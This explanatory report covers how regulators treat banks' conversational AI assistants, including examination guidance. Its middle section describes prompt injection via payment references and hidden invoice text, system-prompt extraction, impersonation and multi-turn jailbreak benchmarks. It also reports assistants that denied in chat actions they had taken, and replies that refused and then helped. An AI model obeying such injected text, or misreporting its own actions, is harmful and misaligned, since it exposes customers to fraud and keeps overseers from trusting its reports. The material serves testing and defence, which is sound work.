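# What financial regulators require when banks deploy conversational AI

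## How bank assistants work and who makes the rules

A bank assistant is a conversational system that a bank offers its customers in its app, on its website or by phone. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Older banking chatbots matched each question to a prewritten reply, but an assistant composes each reply afresh, so the bank cannot read all the answers in advance. Some assistants can also look up a customer's account or change something in it. None of the United States, the EU, the UK or Singapore has a single law for these systems. Instead, a bank that deploys one works under rules on consumer protection, personal data, payments, suppliers and computer security. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules without language models in mind, and supervisors are issuing a growing body of advice about AI alongside them.

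Automated customer service is now common, but agents that move money are still rare, at least in Britain. Estimates of how common assistants are depend on what is counted. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed UK financial firms, and 105 of them answered detailed questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 16% of these firms used agents for automated customer communications and 34% either did or planned to. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as starting payments. The respondents include insurers and investment firms, not only banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports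 that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but that figure includes fraud alerts and tools that help call-centre staff. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) uses the broadest category, AI-powered customer support, and puts its use at 67% of established firms worldwide.

### The parts of an assistant

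The language model is only one part of a bank assistant, and the bank often rents it from a supplier. The rest is software that controls what the model reads and what happens to the text it writes. Suppose a customer logs in to the app and asks why they paid £42 to a company called Northgate.

The software first assembles a text for the model. The text begins with the bank's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out the assistant's job and its limits. For example, they may tell it to answer questions about the bank's products, give no investment advice, and pass bereavements to staff. The conversation so far follows. The software then searches an index of bank documents, such as fee schedules and card terms, and adds the passages closest to the question. This step, called retrieval, means the model can base its answer on the current fee schedule rather than on what it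 learned in training. The text ends with a list of the available tools and a short description of each.

A tool is a function in the bank's software that the model can request but cannot run. For the Northgate question, the model writes a request for the transaction search. The software checks the request, runs the search on the bank's records, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then writes a reply. Filters may check incoming messages for attempts to subvert the assistant and outgoing replies for details such as card numbers. Some filters look for fixed patterns, while others are language models that can make errors themselves. If a filter flags a message or reply, if the customer asks for a person, or if the bank has reserved the subject for its staff, the software transfers the conversation to an employee.

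The model receives all of this as one run of text, so the bank's instructions, the customer's words and a line from a PDF arrive in much the same form. Suppliers train models to give the bank's instructions priority, but models can still fail to do so. The bank has firmer control over the tools. If the transaction search takes the customer's identity from the login, no wording in the chat can make it return another customer's transactions. If the model supplies the account number instead, other customers' privacy depends on the model never supplying the wrong one.

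### Three levels of access

A bank's assistant might answer product questions, read a customer's transactions and open card disputes, in which the customer challenges a charge and the bank investigates and may return the money. The bank could add these abilities one at a time, and each would change the risks.

An *answering assistant* has only general information, such as the card's foreign-transaction fee. Anyone can use it without logging in, and it has no access to customer records. If someone manipulates it, the harm is mostly limited to what it says. It may promise a fee waiver that the bank never approved, or reproduce its standing instructions.

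Adding transaction search makes the assistant an *account-reading assistant*, which can also read the customer's own records. The bank now has to establish who is asking, and personal data passes through the model, often on a supplier's computers, and into logs. Reading the account also lets strangers who never talk to the assistant put text into the model's input, because a merchant chooses the name that appears on a card statement and anyone who sends the customer money can write the payment reference.

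An assistant that can open disputes is an *acting assistant*, meaning it can change records or start transactions. Its failures can cause harm even if nobody reads and believes its replies. A false dispute can trigger an investigation, a temporary refund and a claim against the merchant, and a customer who wants free goods can keep trying different stories until one works. The bank can limit this power considerably by making the tool accept only transactions from the logged-in customer's own list, capping the number of disputes per month, and having the customer confirm each one on a separate screen that the model cannot fill in.

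The risk therefore has little to do with how sophisticated the model is. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, takes the same view in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) wrote that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), other relevant factors could include whether the bank can reverse a decision and how broad the system's permissions are. On both counts, a dispute carries less risk than a payment. Staff can close a mistaken dispute, but money sent by instant transfer often cannot be recovered.

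The bank can also have an employee oversee the model's changes to the record. In the OCC's usage, a "human in the loop" generally reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Customers seem to want human oversight when they dispute a transaction. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Auriemma Group, 56% of US debit card holders called it very important in resolving disputed transactions, according to EMARKETER's *Nearly half of US banks have rolled out genAI in 2025* (2025). Asking the customer to tap a "confirm" button helps protect an honest customer from the assistant's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the bank from a customer who is lying.

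### Hostile conversation and red-team evidence

An *adversarial conversational failure* is a harmful disclosure, statement or action that someone provokes through words in the chat or in material the assistant reads. For example, a caller might talk a phone assistant past its identity check and hear a stranger's transactions, or a customer might persuade the assistant to promise a refund or open a baseless dispute. Misquoting a fee to an honest customer is also a failure, and the bank may owe the customer something, but it isn't adversarial because nobody provoked it.

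An attacker can manipulate the assistant without taking part in the conversation. In *prompt injection*, the assistant follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a document or a payment reference. A fraudster might send the customer one penny with a reference telling the assistant to dispute the last payment to Northgate. The next time the customer asks about recent transactions, that reference becomes part of the text the model reads. In a question to banks about AI and computer incidents, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) lists prompt injection as one possible cause of operational disruption.

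A bank can try to find such failures before attackers do by attacking its own assistant or hiring someone to do it. *Red-team evidence* is the documented result of these deliberate attempts, with the method, the counts and the fixes. The main number usually reported is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure the testers are looking for. If testers make 400 attempts to extract another customer's transactions and 6 of them work, the rate is 1.5%. Even a low rate can matter because attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries would be 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The rate also applies only to one version of the assistant and one set of attacks, and a model update can change it.

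Many firms have AI policies but do little checking. DIGIT reported that 94% of firms that answered the full set of questions in the UK survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic reviews.

### The ladder of authority

Whether a bank has to produce such evidence depends on what kind of document asks for it. The documents form a ladder, from statutes at the top to voluntary frameworks at the bottom. These are US examples that could bear on the card dispute:

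| Kind of document | Example | If the bank departs from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Agencies can order it to stop, repay customers and pay penalties; customers can sue |
| Regulation | Regulation E, under that Act | Largely the same as for the statute |
| Supervisory guidance | 2023 interagency guidance on third-party relationships | No penalty for the departure itself; examiners can object if the practice is unsafe or unlawful |
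| Examiner framework | The OCC's 2026 framework | No direct consequence, but examiners may ask about it |
| Voluntary framework | AI Risk Management Framework of the standards agency NIST | None, unless the bank has promised to follow it |

Regulation E covers debit cards; credit cards have a separate statute and regulation. Once a customer gives notice of an error, the bank generally has 10 business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally credits the account. The bank still has this duty when the customer deals with an assistant instead of a call centre. Morrison Foerster summarises the OCC's framework as accepting that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. The binding rules that apply to assistants mostly concern outcomes (the dispute, the disclosure, the misleading statement) and rarely mention the technology.

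Supervisory guidance is a supervisor's published view of good practice. Under rules that the US banking agencies adopted in 2021, guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners may not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply with it. They can still object to the underlying practice, and guidance is often the best available guide to what they will consider unsafe. Much of the guidance relevant to assistants concerns *model risk management*, which is how a bank validates, monitors and governs models so that errors or misuse do not cause loss. The OCC's 2026 guidance on this, however, excludes generative AI. Another large part concerns *third-party risk management*, which is how a bank selects, contracts with, monitors and leaves its suppliers.

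An examiner framework is a supervisor's written advice to its own staff on what to consider when inspecting a bank. The OCC announced its framework on 4 November 2026 in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence. The name follows an executive order and does not imply anything smarter than a person. The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It uses weaker wording than a regulation, saying that a bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure, whereas Regulation E says that a bank "shall" investigate. Banks would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because an examination will probably go badly if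 the bank cannot tell the examiner which records its assistant can change, even though that alone breaks no rule.

A voluntary framework can still have legal consequences. If a bank promises in a contract to follow one, the other party can enforce that promise, and if the bank falsely advertises that it follows one, the advertisement may be deceptive.

Other jurisdictions use different labels. An EU regulation is legislation that binds banks directly, so it is closer to a US statute than to an agency's rule. EBA guidelines are weaker, but EU law requires banks to make every effort to comply with them, and a national supervisor that declines to apply one has to give its reasons. In the UK, Parliament has given supervisors the power to write binding rules. They also publish non-binding material, such as the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. In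 Singapore, banks must follow a supervisor's "notices" but not its "guidelines", though a bank that neglects the guidelines can expect a worse risk assessment.

### Who supervises what

Most banks answer to several authorities at once, usually one for the bank's soundness and others for its treatment of customers and their data.

- **United States.** The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the state-chartered banks that have not. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes most federal consumer-finance rules, including Regulation E, and supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with them. States charter and examine banks of their own and pass their own consumer and privacy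 laws.
- **European Union.** In the euro area the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises significant banks directly, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones under ECB oversight. The EBA drafts technical standards and guidelines for the whole EU. National data protection authorities enforce privacy law. Risks from banks' use of AI are a key element of the supervisory priorities for 2026–28, the ECB (2026) wrote in a letter to a member of the European Parliament.
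- **United Kingdom.** The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, looks after the soundness of banks. The FCA supervises how they treat customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. The Bank of England and the PRA have told ministers that AI is a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).
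- **Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both the central bank and the supervisor of the whole financial sector, covering soundness and conduct alike. A separate commission enforces the general law on personal data.

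## How bank assistants fail under hostile users

A hostile user can make a bank assistant fail in at least five ways. These overlap because some describe the harm and others how it happens, so one attack can involve several. Most of the evidence comes from tests on simulated banks, but security researchers have also found and published flaws in the assistants of two real banks.

### Five kinds of failure

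Users can trick an assistant into revealing the bank's confidential rules. Suppose a bank instructs its assistant to accept card disputes under £25 without further checks, and a user who claims to be writing a training manual asks for the dispute rules as a table. If the assistant supplies them, no customer data leaks, but the user learns that they can avoid further checks by keeping each false dispute under £25.

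An assistant may disclose account information to an impostor or act on the impostor's instructions. For example, a man who knows his former wife's date of birth and address might phone and claim to act for her, or use a synthetic voice to pass as her. The assistant may read out her recent transactions. It may also change the phone number that receives her security codes, which could let him take over the account.

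Hostile users can push a bank's assistant into giving false or forbidden advice or promises. A customer who wants £900 back for a cancelled holiday keeps pressing until the assistant promises a refund. Another gets it to recommend a fund, although its instructions forbid investment advice. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) includes a simulated customer, a polite, persistent 72-year-old, who tries to extract commitments from a bank's agent and then exploit its inability to deliver on them. Whether a bank must honour such a promise is a legal question, but it will at least have to deal with a complaint.

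In prompt injection, an assistant obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. For example, an invoice can contain white text on a white background, which the customer cannot see but the assistant reads. If the customer uploads the invoice and asks the assistant to save the supplier's details, the hidden text may make it save a fraudster's account number instead. The customer in this case is honest and is usually the victim.

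An assistant can refuse a request and then help anyway. For example, a user asks how to deposit cash without triggering a money-laundering check. The assistant says it can't help, then explains which patterns the bank looks for. Software that searches replies for a refusal would count this reply as a successful refusal.

### What models give away in conversation

*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) describes automated attacks on 24 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each set up as a bank's customer-service assistant. The attacks succeeded between 1% and just over 64% of the time, depending on the model. The most effective categories of attack had average success rates above 30%.

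One model listed the weights in a credit-scoring formula when asked a question framed as a researcher's inquiry. Another reply to a simple request about formatting contained detailed internal documents on eligibility. Some models declined to give information and then disclosed it in the same reply. Leal's article does not establish whether the model took the scoring weights from confidential instructions or made them up. Only the first would be a leak, but invented lending criteria could still mislead a customer.

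Leal is the lead applied AI researcher at TELUS Digital, an outsourcing company that sells automated red-team testing under the name Fortify. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that banks need such tests. TELUS Digital (2026) released its second, larger edition in May, with more than 620,000 tests of 34 models from ten providers. It told each model to act as a bank's assistant and specified which topics it could and could not help with. It then used Fortify to produce the attacks, with a customised AI model generating attempts to make the assistant break its instructions.

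In *620,000 AI attacks*, TELUS Digital used 750 attacks in 15 categories. If it spread the runs evenly, it tried each attack about 24 times on each model. Repetition is useful because a model can block an attack nine times and fail on the tenth. TELUS Digital counted a reply as a failure if the model complied, or if it refused but then engaged with the request.

Attack success rates ranged from 1.3% to 93%. Ten models stayed below 5%, five of them Anthropic's Claude models. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time against models that reason before they reply and 55.1% of the time against those that don't. They succeeded 86% of the time against the smallest models, which a bank might choose because they are cheap and fast. TELUS Digital found that newer models generally resisted attacks better. The highest success rate was much higher than in the first edition, but the second edition covered 14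 open-source models instead of two.

These rates are more useful for choosing a model than for judging the danger to a bank's customers. The attacks covered subjects such as self-harm and terrorism as well as fraud and private data, and an overall success rate counts all failures equally, whatever their severity. Neither edition's published account mentions customer records or bank tools that the model could misuse. TELUS Digital points out that guardrails, such as filters on messages and replies, can greatly reduce the risk from even the weakest models.

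A model that refuses one hostile message may still give way later in the conversation. Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* with CNFinBench, a set of financial tasks that includes 321 hostile dialogues of four turns each. A second language model plays the attacker. After each reply, it chooses a tactic, such as softening the request, claiming authority or creating urgency, and uses it in the next message.

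OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 99.9 out of 100 at rejecting single hostile requests aimed at a financial application. It scored 44.6 in the four-turn dialogues about abusing such an application's privileges and processes. The gap is not an exact measure of decline because the dialogues use a different scale, on which a model starts with 100 points and loses some for each violation. But violations also increased within the dialogues, where the scale stays the same. Across the 22 models, the average number of violations in this category rose from 0.25 in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth.

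All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks for longer. Still, a bank that tests its assistant with only single messages will probably underestimate what a persistent user can do. The finance study *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) addresses this by continuing the conversation whenever a single prompt fails.

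### When the customer is a fraudster

An assistant with access to bank tools can cause a loss even when its replies sound proper. To resist a fraudster, it has to verify the user's identity, find the rule that applies, check the account and remember what the user has accidentally revealed, as well as being polite and avoiding forbidden topics.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), released in August, tests these abilities in a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers, 126 accounts and 698 internal policy documents. The agent under test has 17 tools for tasks such as verifying identity, changing contact details, unfreezing cards, filing disputes and transferring money. Another language model plays the caller, following a script that sets out the fraudster's goal, what the fraudster knows and how to apply pressure.

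Pai and Xian wrote 150 such scenarios by hand and used 107 of them for the published results. Ninety cover ten types of fraud, with nine scenarios for each. The other 17 are chained attacks, in which an earlier part of the conversation makes a later, normal-looking request unsafe. For example, a caller admits that the money in an account is another company's payroll, then asks for a transfer between two accounts in the same name. The bank would usually allow this, but the agent should refuse because the caller has said the money belongs to another company.

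The main measure is *attack-security*, the share of tasks in which the agent avoids every prohibited act and handles the case correctly, for instance by refusing or by passing it to staff with the right explanation. The attack success rate is one minus this figure. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 64.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra reached 57.9%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 49.5%.

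Adding up the four models' results shows large differences between types of fraud:

| Attack | What the agent has to do | Tasks handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money mule | Stop a customer from moving or disguising other people's illicit money | 5 of 36 |
| Chained attack | Remember earlier evidence when a later request looks normal | 25 of 68 |
| Scam payment | Protect a genuine customer whom a fraudster has tricked into paying | 14 of 36 |
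| False dispute or refund claim | Notice that the account records contradict the story | 16 of 36 |
| Account takeover | Keep stolen details from becoming control of the account | 24 of 36 |
| Prompt injection | Treat instructions in records or documents as data | 27 of 36 |
| Data theft | Enforce limits on who may see which records | 28 of 36 |
| Card fraud | Keep card freezes, PIN rules and spending controls in place | 30 of 36 |

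Three of the four weakest results involve money mules, scam victims and customers with false disputes, all of whom may well be who they claim to be. Better identity checks would not stop them. The agent has to judge whether a request is safe even when the right person is making it, which is harder to reduce to a fixed check. The figures are rough because each model faced only nine tasks of each type.

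In the main runs, the agents also had help that a real one might not have, because their searches of the policy documents returned the ones Pai and Xian had marked as relevant. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right policy with a full set of search tools, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the fall to poor searching, although they had matched documents to only 21 of the 107 tasks.

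An agent can block a fraudulent transfer and still fail the task, because it must meet every one of the task's written requirements. These can include recognising the warning sign and logging important actions. The published runs included no honest customers, so they can't show how many legitimate requests an agent would turn away to achieve its score.

Pai and Xian call the results preliminary. Each model tried each task once, and the same small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Nano, played the fraudster and graded the conversations. They avoided using more heavily safety-trained models, such as Claude Fable 5, as the fraudster because these often declined the role. The grader worked from the transcript, without a separate check of tool calls and account changes. Pai and Xian warn that such a grader can pass a conversation in which the agent took an unsafe action.

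### The same model in different software

To avoid that problem, Huyut's *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) scored a simulated bank's assistant from the log of its actions. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, wanted to know how much an assistant's compliance depends on its *harness*, the software around the model.

The study, released in November, used four models that a bank could run on its own computers. Each model worked in five harnesses:

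- **Pipeline.** The software looks up everything relevant in advance, and the model returns one list of actions together with a message to the customer.
- **Tool loop.** The model reads the bank's whole manual and calls one tool at a time, seeing each result before it decides what to do next.
- **Policy by search.** The same loop, except that the model has to search for passages of the manual.
- **Long memory.** The tool loop with 80 harmless entries of customer history added.
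- **Reviewer.** The tool loop with a second copy of the same model, which approves or blocks each message and each action that would change a record.

Every combination was tested on the same 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The bank's rules paraphrase EU law on matters such as consumer credit, payments and data protection, though some are stricter than the law. In one set of cases, customers want to withdraw from a loan, which the rules allow for 14 days. Processing the withdrawal on day 30 is a *violation*, meaning a forbidden action or statement. Failing to process it on day five is an *over-refusal*, meaning the assistant did not do something the rules required. A case counts as correct if it contains neither. A fixed program, not a language model, scored the cases. The simulated bank carried out any forbidden action the model requested.

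Averaged over the four models, the share of correct cases varied modestly with the harness, from 87.3% to 92.1%. qwen3.8-flash-next varied much more. It scored highest of the four with the reviewer (93.6%) and lowest when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Another model hardly changed. The statistical test for whether the harness's effect differs between models fell just short of the usual threshold, so the pattern may partly be chance. Even so, a bank should be cautious about relying on results from testing a model in someone else's software.

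Adding the reviewer cut the violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing over-refusals. It did not help with the 14-day withdrawal rule, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days the same way as the model it was checking. Ordinary code can count days reliably, so a bank would do better to enforce such a rule in code than with another model.

Huyut also found that in 26% of the conversations that contained a violation, the assistant denied the action it had just taken. Typically, it processed a loan withdrawal requested after the deadline. When the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and that it could not process the withdrawal. The bank's records would show the withdrawal, but anyone who checked only the chat would have marked it as a correct refusal.

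The pipeline had the highest share of these denials, at 41%, possibly because the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several cases it identified its mistake about the date halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. The test may also have encouraged some denials, because the customer's second message was scripted on the assumption that the assistant had refused. Huyut treats the 26% as approximate.

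The customers in this study were ordinary or impatient people, and none was trying to defraud the bank, so the study doesn't measure resistance to attack. Huyut tested mild pressure by having a hurried customer threaten to leave and reminding the assistant about satisfaction targets. Violations rose only from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. But the study shows that an assistant can break rules without any attacker, and a fraudster who discovered that an assistant miscounts days could exploit the error.

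### Attacks through documents and payments

Simulated banks may lack the defences of real ones, so flaws in live systems are valuable evidence. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company found in its own bank's assistant. The assistant could read customer data and start actions. The company published the details in August, after the bank fixed the flaw.

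The weakness was partly an old one, *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in someone else's browser. Websites normally prevent this by displaying outside text as plain text, but the bank's chat window sometimes treated the assistant's replies as part of the web page. So anyone who could get the assistant to repeat a piece of code could run it in the customer's logged-in session.

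Positive Security showed two ways for an outsider to do this. One was to hide text in a PDF that the customer would upload for an everyday task, such as adding a payee. The other was to use the reference on a tiny bank transfer. Limits on length and characters would normally make it hard to put code in a payment reference, but the assistant itself could help an attacker get round them.

In the demonstration, the code only retrieved the user's own email address. Positive Security thought the code could have done much more, with only the bank's additional login checks preventing it from emptying the account. The payment route was less complete than the PDF route. To avoid sending many suspicious payments through a live bank, the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own chat message.

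Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July. After a reminder, the bank acknowledged the report on the afternoon of 15 July and announced a repair less than three hours later. It had at first misjudged the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. A quick retest suggested that the chat window now always displayed replies as plain text. The repair closed this route into the customer's session, but it did not stop hidden text from influencing what the assistant writes.

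Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents for clients, found that a €0.02 transfer could make a European bank's assistant show a customer a fake request to log in again. The instructions were hidden in the transfer's description, which the assistant read when the customer asked to see recent transactions. The fake request appeared inside the bank's own app and could include details of the customer's real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The bank's filters didn't stop the attack because the text looked harmless on its own.

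Blue41 and the bank then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the problem. The options they had discussed included giving the assistant fewer fields written by outsiders and restricting the links it can show. Blue41 profits from concern about such attacks, and this was also a controlled demonstration, but it shows that an assistant can help someone steal money even if it can't move money itself.

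### From failure rates to losses

Neither of these demonstrations involved a real theft. The closest public example comes from outside banking. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, which let them reset the passwords, as SecurityWeek reported. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people as affected.

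Meta's AI support bot helped impostors seize Instagram accounts on a large scale, but the model was only part of the cause. Meta blamed a bug in separate software that should have compared the new email address with the one on file, according to GovTech's *How many Instagram accounts were hacked using an AI support bot?* The attackers said their method failed on accounts with a second login step, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026). A bank that requires such a step before changing contact details would probably have stopped this attack, however persuasive the impostor.

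Other recent losses and leaks at banks involved AI but not a customer-facing assistant. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) describes how scammers deceived the chairman of Fideuram, part of the Intesa group, into having his finance department arrange transfers abroad. The OECD's *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026) reports that an employee at Community Bank in the United States uploaded customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unauthorised AI application. Neither case shows how well a bank's assistant resists manipulation, so counting them as assistant failures would overstate how often assistants have failed.

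Test results cannot fill the gap, because a success rate is only one part of a loss. Roughly:

*expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × average loss per success*

The simulations estimate only the success rate, and for an invented bank. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year to get money through false disputes, 40% succeed and each success costs the bank £200. The expected loss is £80,000. If the bank limits automatic refunds to £25, the expected loss falls to at most £10,000 with the same model and success rate, unless fraudsters try more often in response. Pai and Xian do not claim to estimate how common fraud is, and the sums of money in their scenarios are not observed losses.

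The lack of public cases of theft through a bank's assistant is only weak evidence that such theft is rare. Few of the firms in the UK survey expected to let agents start payments, so fraudsters have had little to attack. A bank may also record a false dispute as ordinary fraud without noticing that the assistant made it possible. And if the assistant denies in the chat an action it took in the account, staff who review conversations will have no reason to look further.

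## Preparing for examination in the United States

US examiners can ask a bank how it prevents failures like these, but federal bank supervisors have set no enforceable standard for testing an assistant. They issued general guidance on testing models in 2011, then replaced it in April 2026 with looser guidance that does not cover generative AI. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate list of things to consider when a bank uses generative AI.

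An examination is a supervisor's inspection of a bank. Federal law generally requires one every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition, and the OCC keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks all year. Examiners read the bank's files, question its staff and check samples of its work. If they find a significant weakness, they can issue a *matter requiring attention*, a written criticism that they expect the bank to act on. Their findings are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what examiners asked about a particular AI assistant or what they thought of the bank's answers.

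### What the 2011 guidance asked for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued guidance on model risk management, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Banks were using more models, partly because of changes to the rules on how much capital they must hold, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year, and boards or their delegates to approve the bank's model policies annually.

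The core of the guidance is easiest to follow with a credit score, which estimates the chance that a borrower will default. The bank had to show that the design of the score made sense, which the agencies called *conceptual soundness*. A simple score might take this form:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × missed payments + c × debt relative to income*

Here *p* is the chance of default, and the bank estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from past loans. A reviewer can check that *b* is positive, since missed payments should raise the risk, and ask whether any of the past loans date from a recession. A language model has billions of such numbers, and no single one represents the rule on disputed card payments. A bank that rents the model usually can't inspect them. It can still review the parts it built, for example by checking whether the dispute tool takes the customer's identity from the login.

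*Outcomes analysis* meant comparing the model's estimates with what later happened. Suppose the score gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, so about 300 should default. If their defaults are independent, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 35. If 450 default, either the score is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank has to find out which.

Most of an assistant's replies can't be checked against a later event, so someone has to define a good reply, and a person or another model has to grade each one. Hostile users can also rephrase a request as often as the bank allows, whereas a loan applicant can't easily keep changing their credit history until they get the score they want. Even if 99% of last month's conversations went well, the bank has learned little about how the assistant will respond to someone who is deliberately looking for requests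 it handles badly.

The agencies also wanted *ongoing monitoring*. For a credit score, the bank can track whether new applicants resemble the borrowers in its original data and how often loan officers override the result. These figures usually change slowly, but an assistant can change overnight when the supplier updates the model or an employee edits the standing instructions. A trick that works on the assistant can also spread among fraudsters within days without lowering the average quality of replies, because attackers are a small share of users.

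Finally, the guidance called for *effective challenge*, meaning that people who had not built the model, and who had the skill and standing to get it changed, should look for its weaknesses. The agencies even suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. A reviewer can rebuild a credit-scoring model from the same data and check whether the results match, but nobody at the bank can rebuild a vendor's language model, which may also answer the same question differently the second time. Effective challenge still applies to assistants better than the guidance's other ideas do, because a red team is a group of independent reviewers who look for weaknesses by attacking the system.

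It was debatable whether the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered assistants. The agencies had defined a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". An assistant produces text, although its language model calculates probabilities to write it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that applying the guidance rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment.

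Banks also had reason to treat the SR 11-7 guidance as more than advice. It was formally non-binding, but the original text did not state this and tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules.

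### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and issued a shorter replacement. The Federal Reserve numbered it SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it to national banks in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The narrower definition of a model now covers only a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

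They also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the $30 billion figure appears to match the OCC's upper limit for community banks.

For models that remain in scope, the agencies dropped the annual review and most of the detailed board duties. How much work a bank should put into a model now depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines its purpose with how much the bank's decisions depend on it. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material.

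The bulletin also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This adds little to the agencies' 2021 rules on guidance, but SR 11-7 had no such statement, and a bank can now quote the bulletin directly.

For assistants, the most important change is a short exclusion. Generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving", the OCC wrote, and so fall outside the guidance. The exclusion applies to a type of model, whereas a bank assistant combines several pieces of software. In an assistant that opens card disputes, the guidance would probably apply as follows:

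| Part of the assistant | Does the April guidance cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Language model that talks to the customer and requests the dispute | No, because it is generative AI |
| Statistical score that estimates whether a dispute is false | Yes, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
| Small trained filter that scores incoming messages for signs of attack | Probably, because it produces an estimate and writes no text |
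| Limit of three automatic refunds a month | No, because it is a fixed rule |

As a result, a bank could have a thorough validation file on the fraud score but none on the language model that determines when to use it. Even that file would not show how the assistant behaves, because a fraudster may get the language model to describe the dispute in a way that produces a low score.

### What still applies to an excluded assistant

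A bank still has to manage the risk of a tool covered by the exclusion. The agencies recommend that it use its broader risk management and governance practices to decide what controls the tool needs, as Sullivan & Cromwell explain. Consumer, privacy and security laws still apply. In a footnote, the agencies also kept the power to act against violations of law and *unsafe or unsound practices* that result from poor management of model risk. An unsafe or unsound practice has traditionally meant one that departs from prudent banking and exposes the bank to an abnormal risk of loss.

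National banks must also meet general safety standards in an appendix to the OCC's regulations. The standards call for internal controls and audits that suit the bank's size and the risk of its activities. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the bank then fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the OCC can issue an enforceable order.

Suppose a bank let its assistant refund disputed payments with no limit and no log. An examiner could not cite the April guidance against the bank, but could object that it had no working control over money leaving its accounts. An examiner would find it much harder to object to a bank that had sensible limits but had never hired a red team. The examiner would have to explain why the missing test made the bank unsafe, with no document to cite that describes adequate testing.

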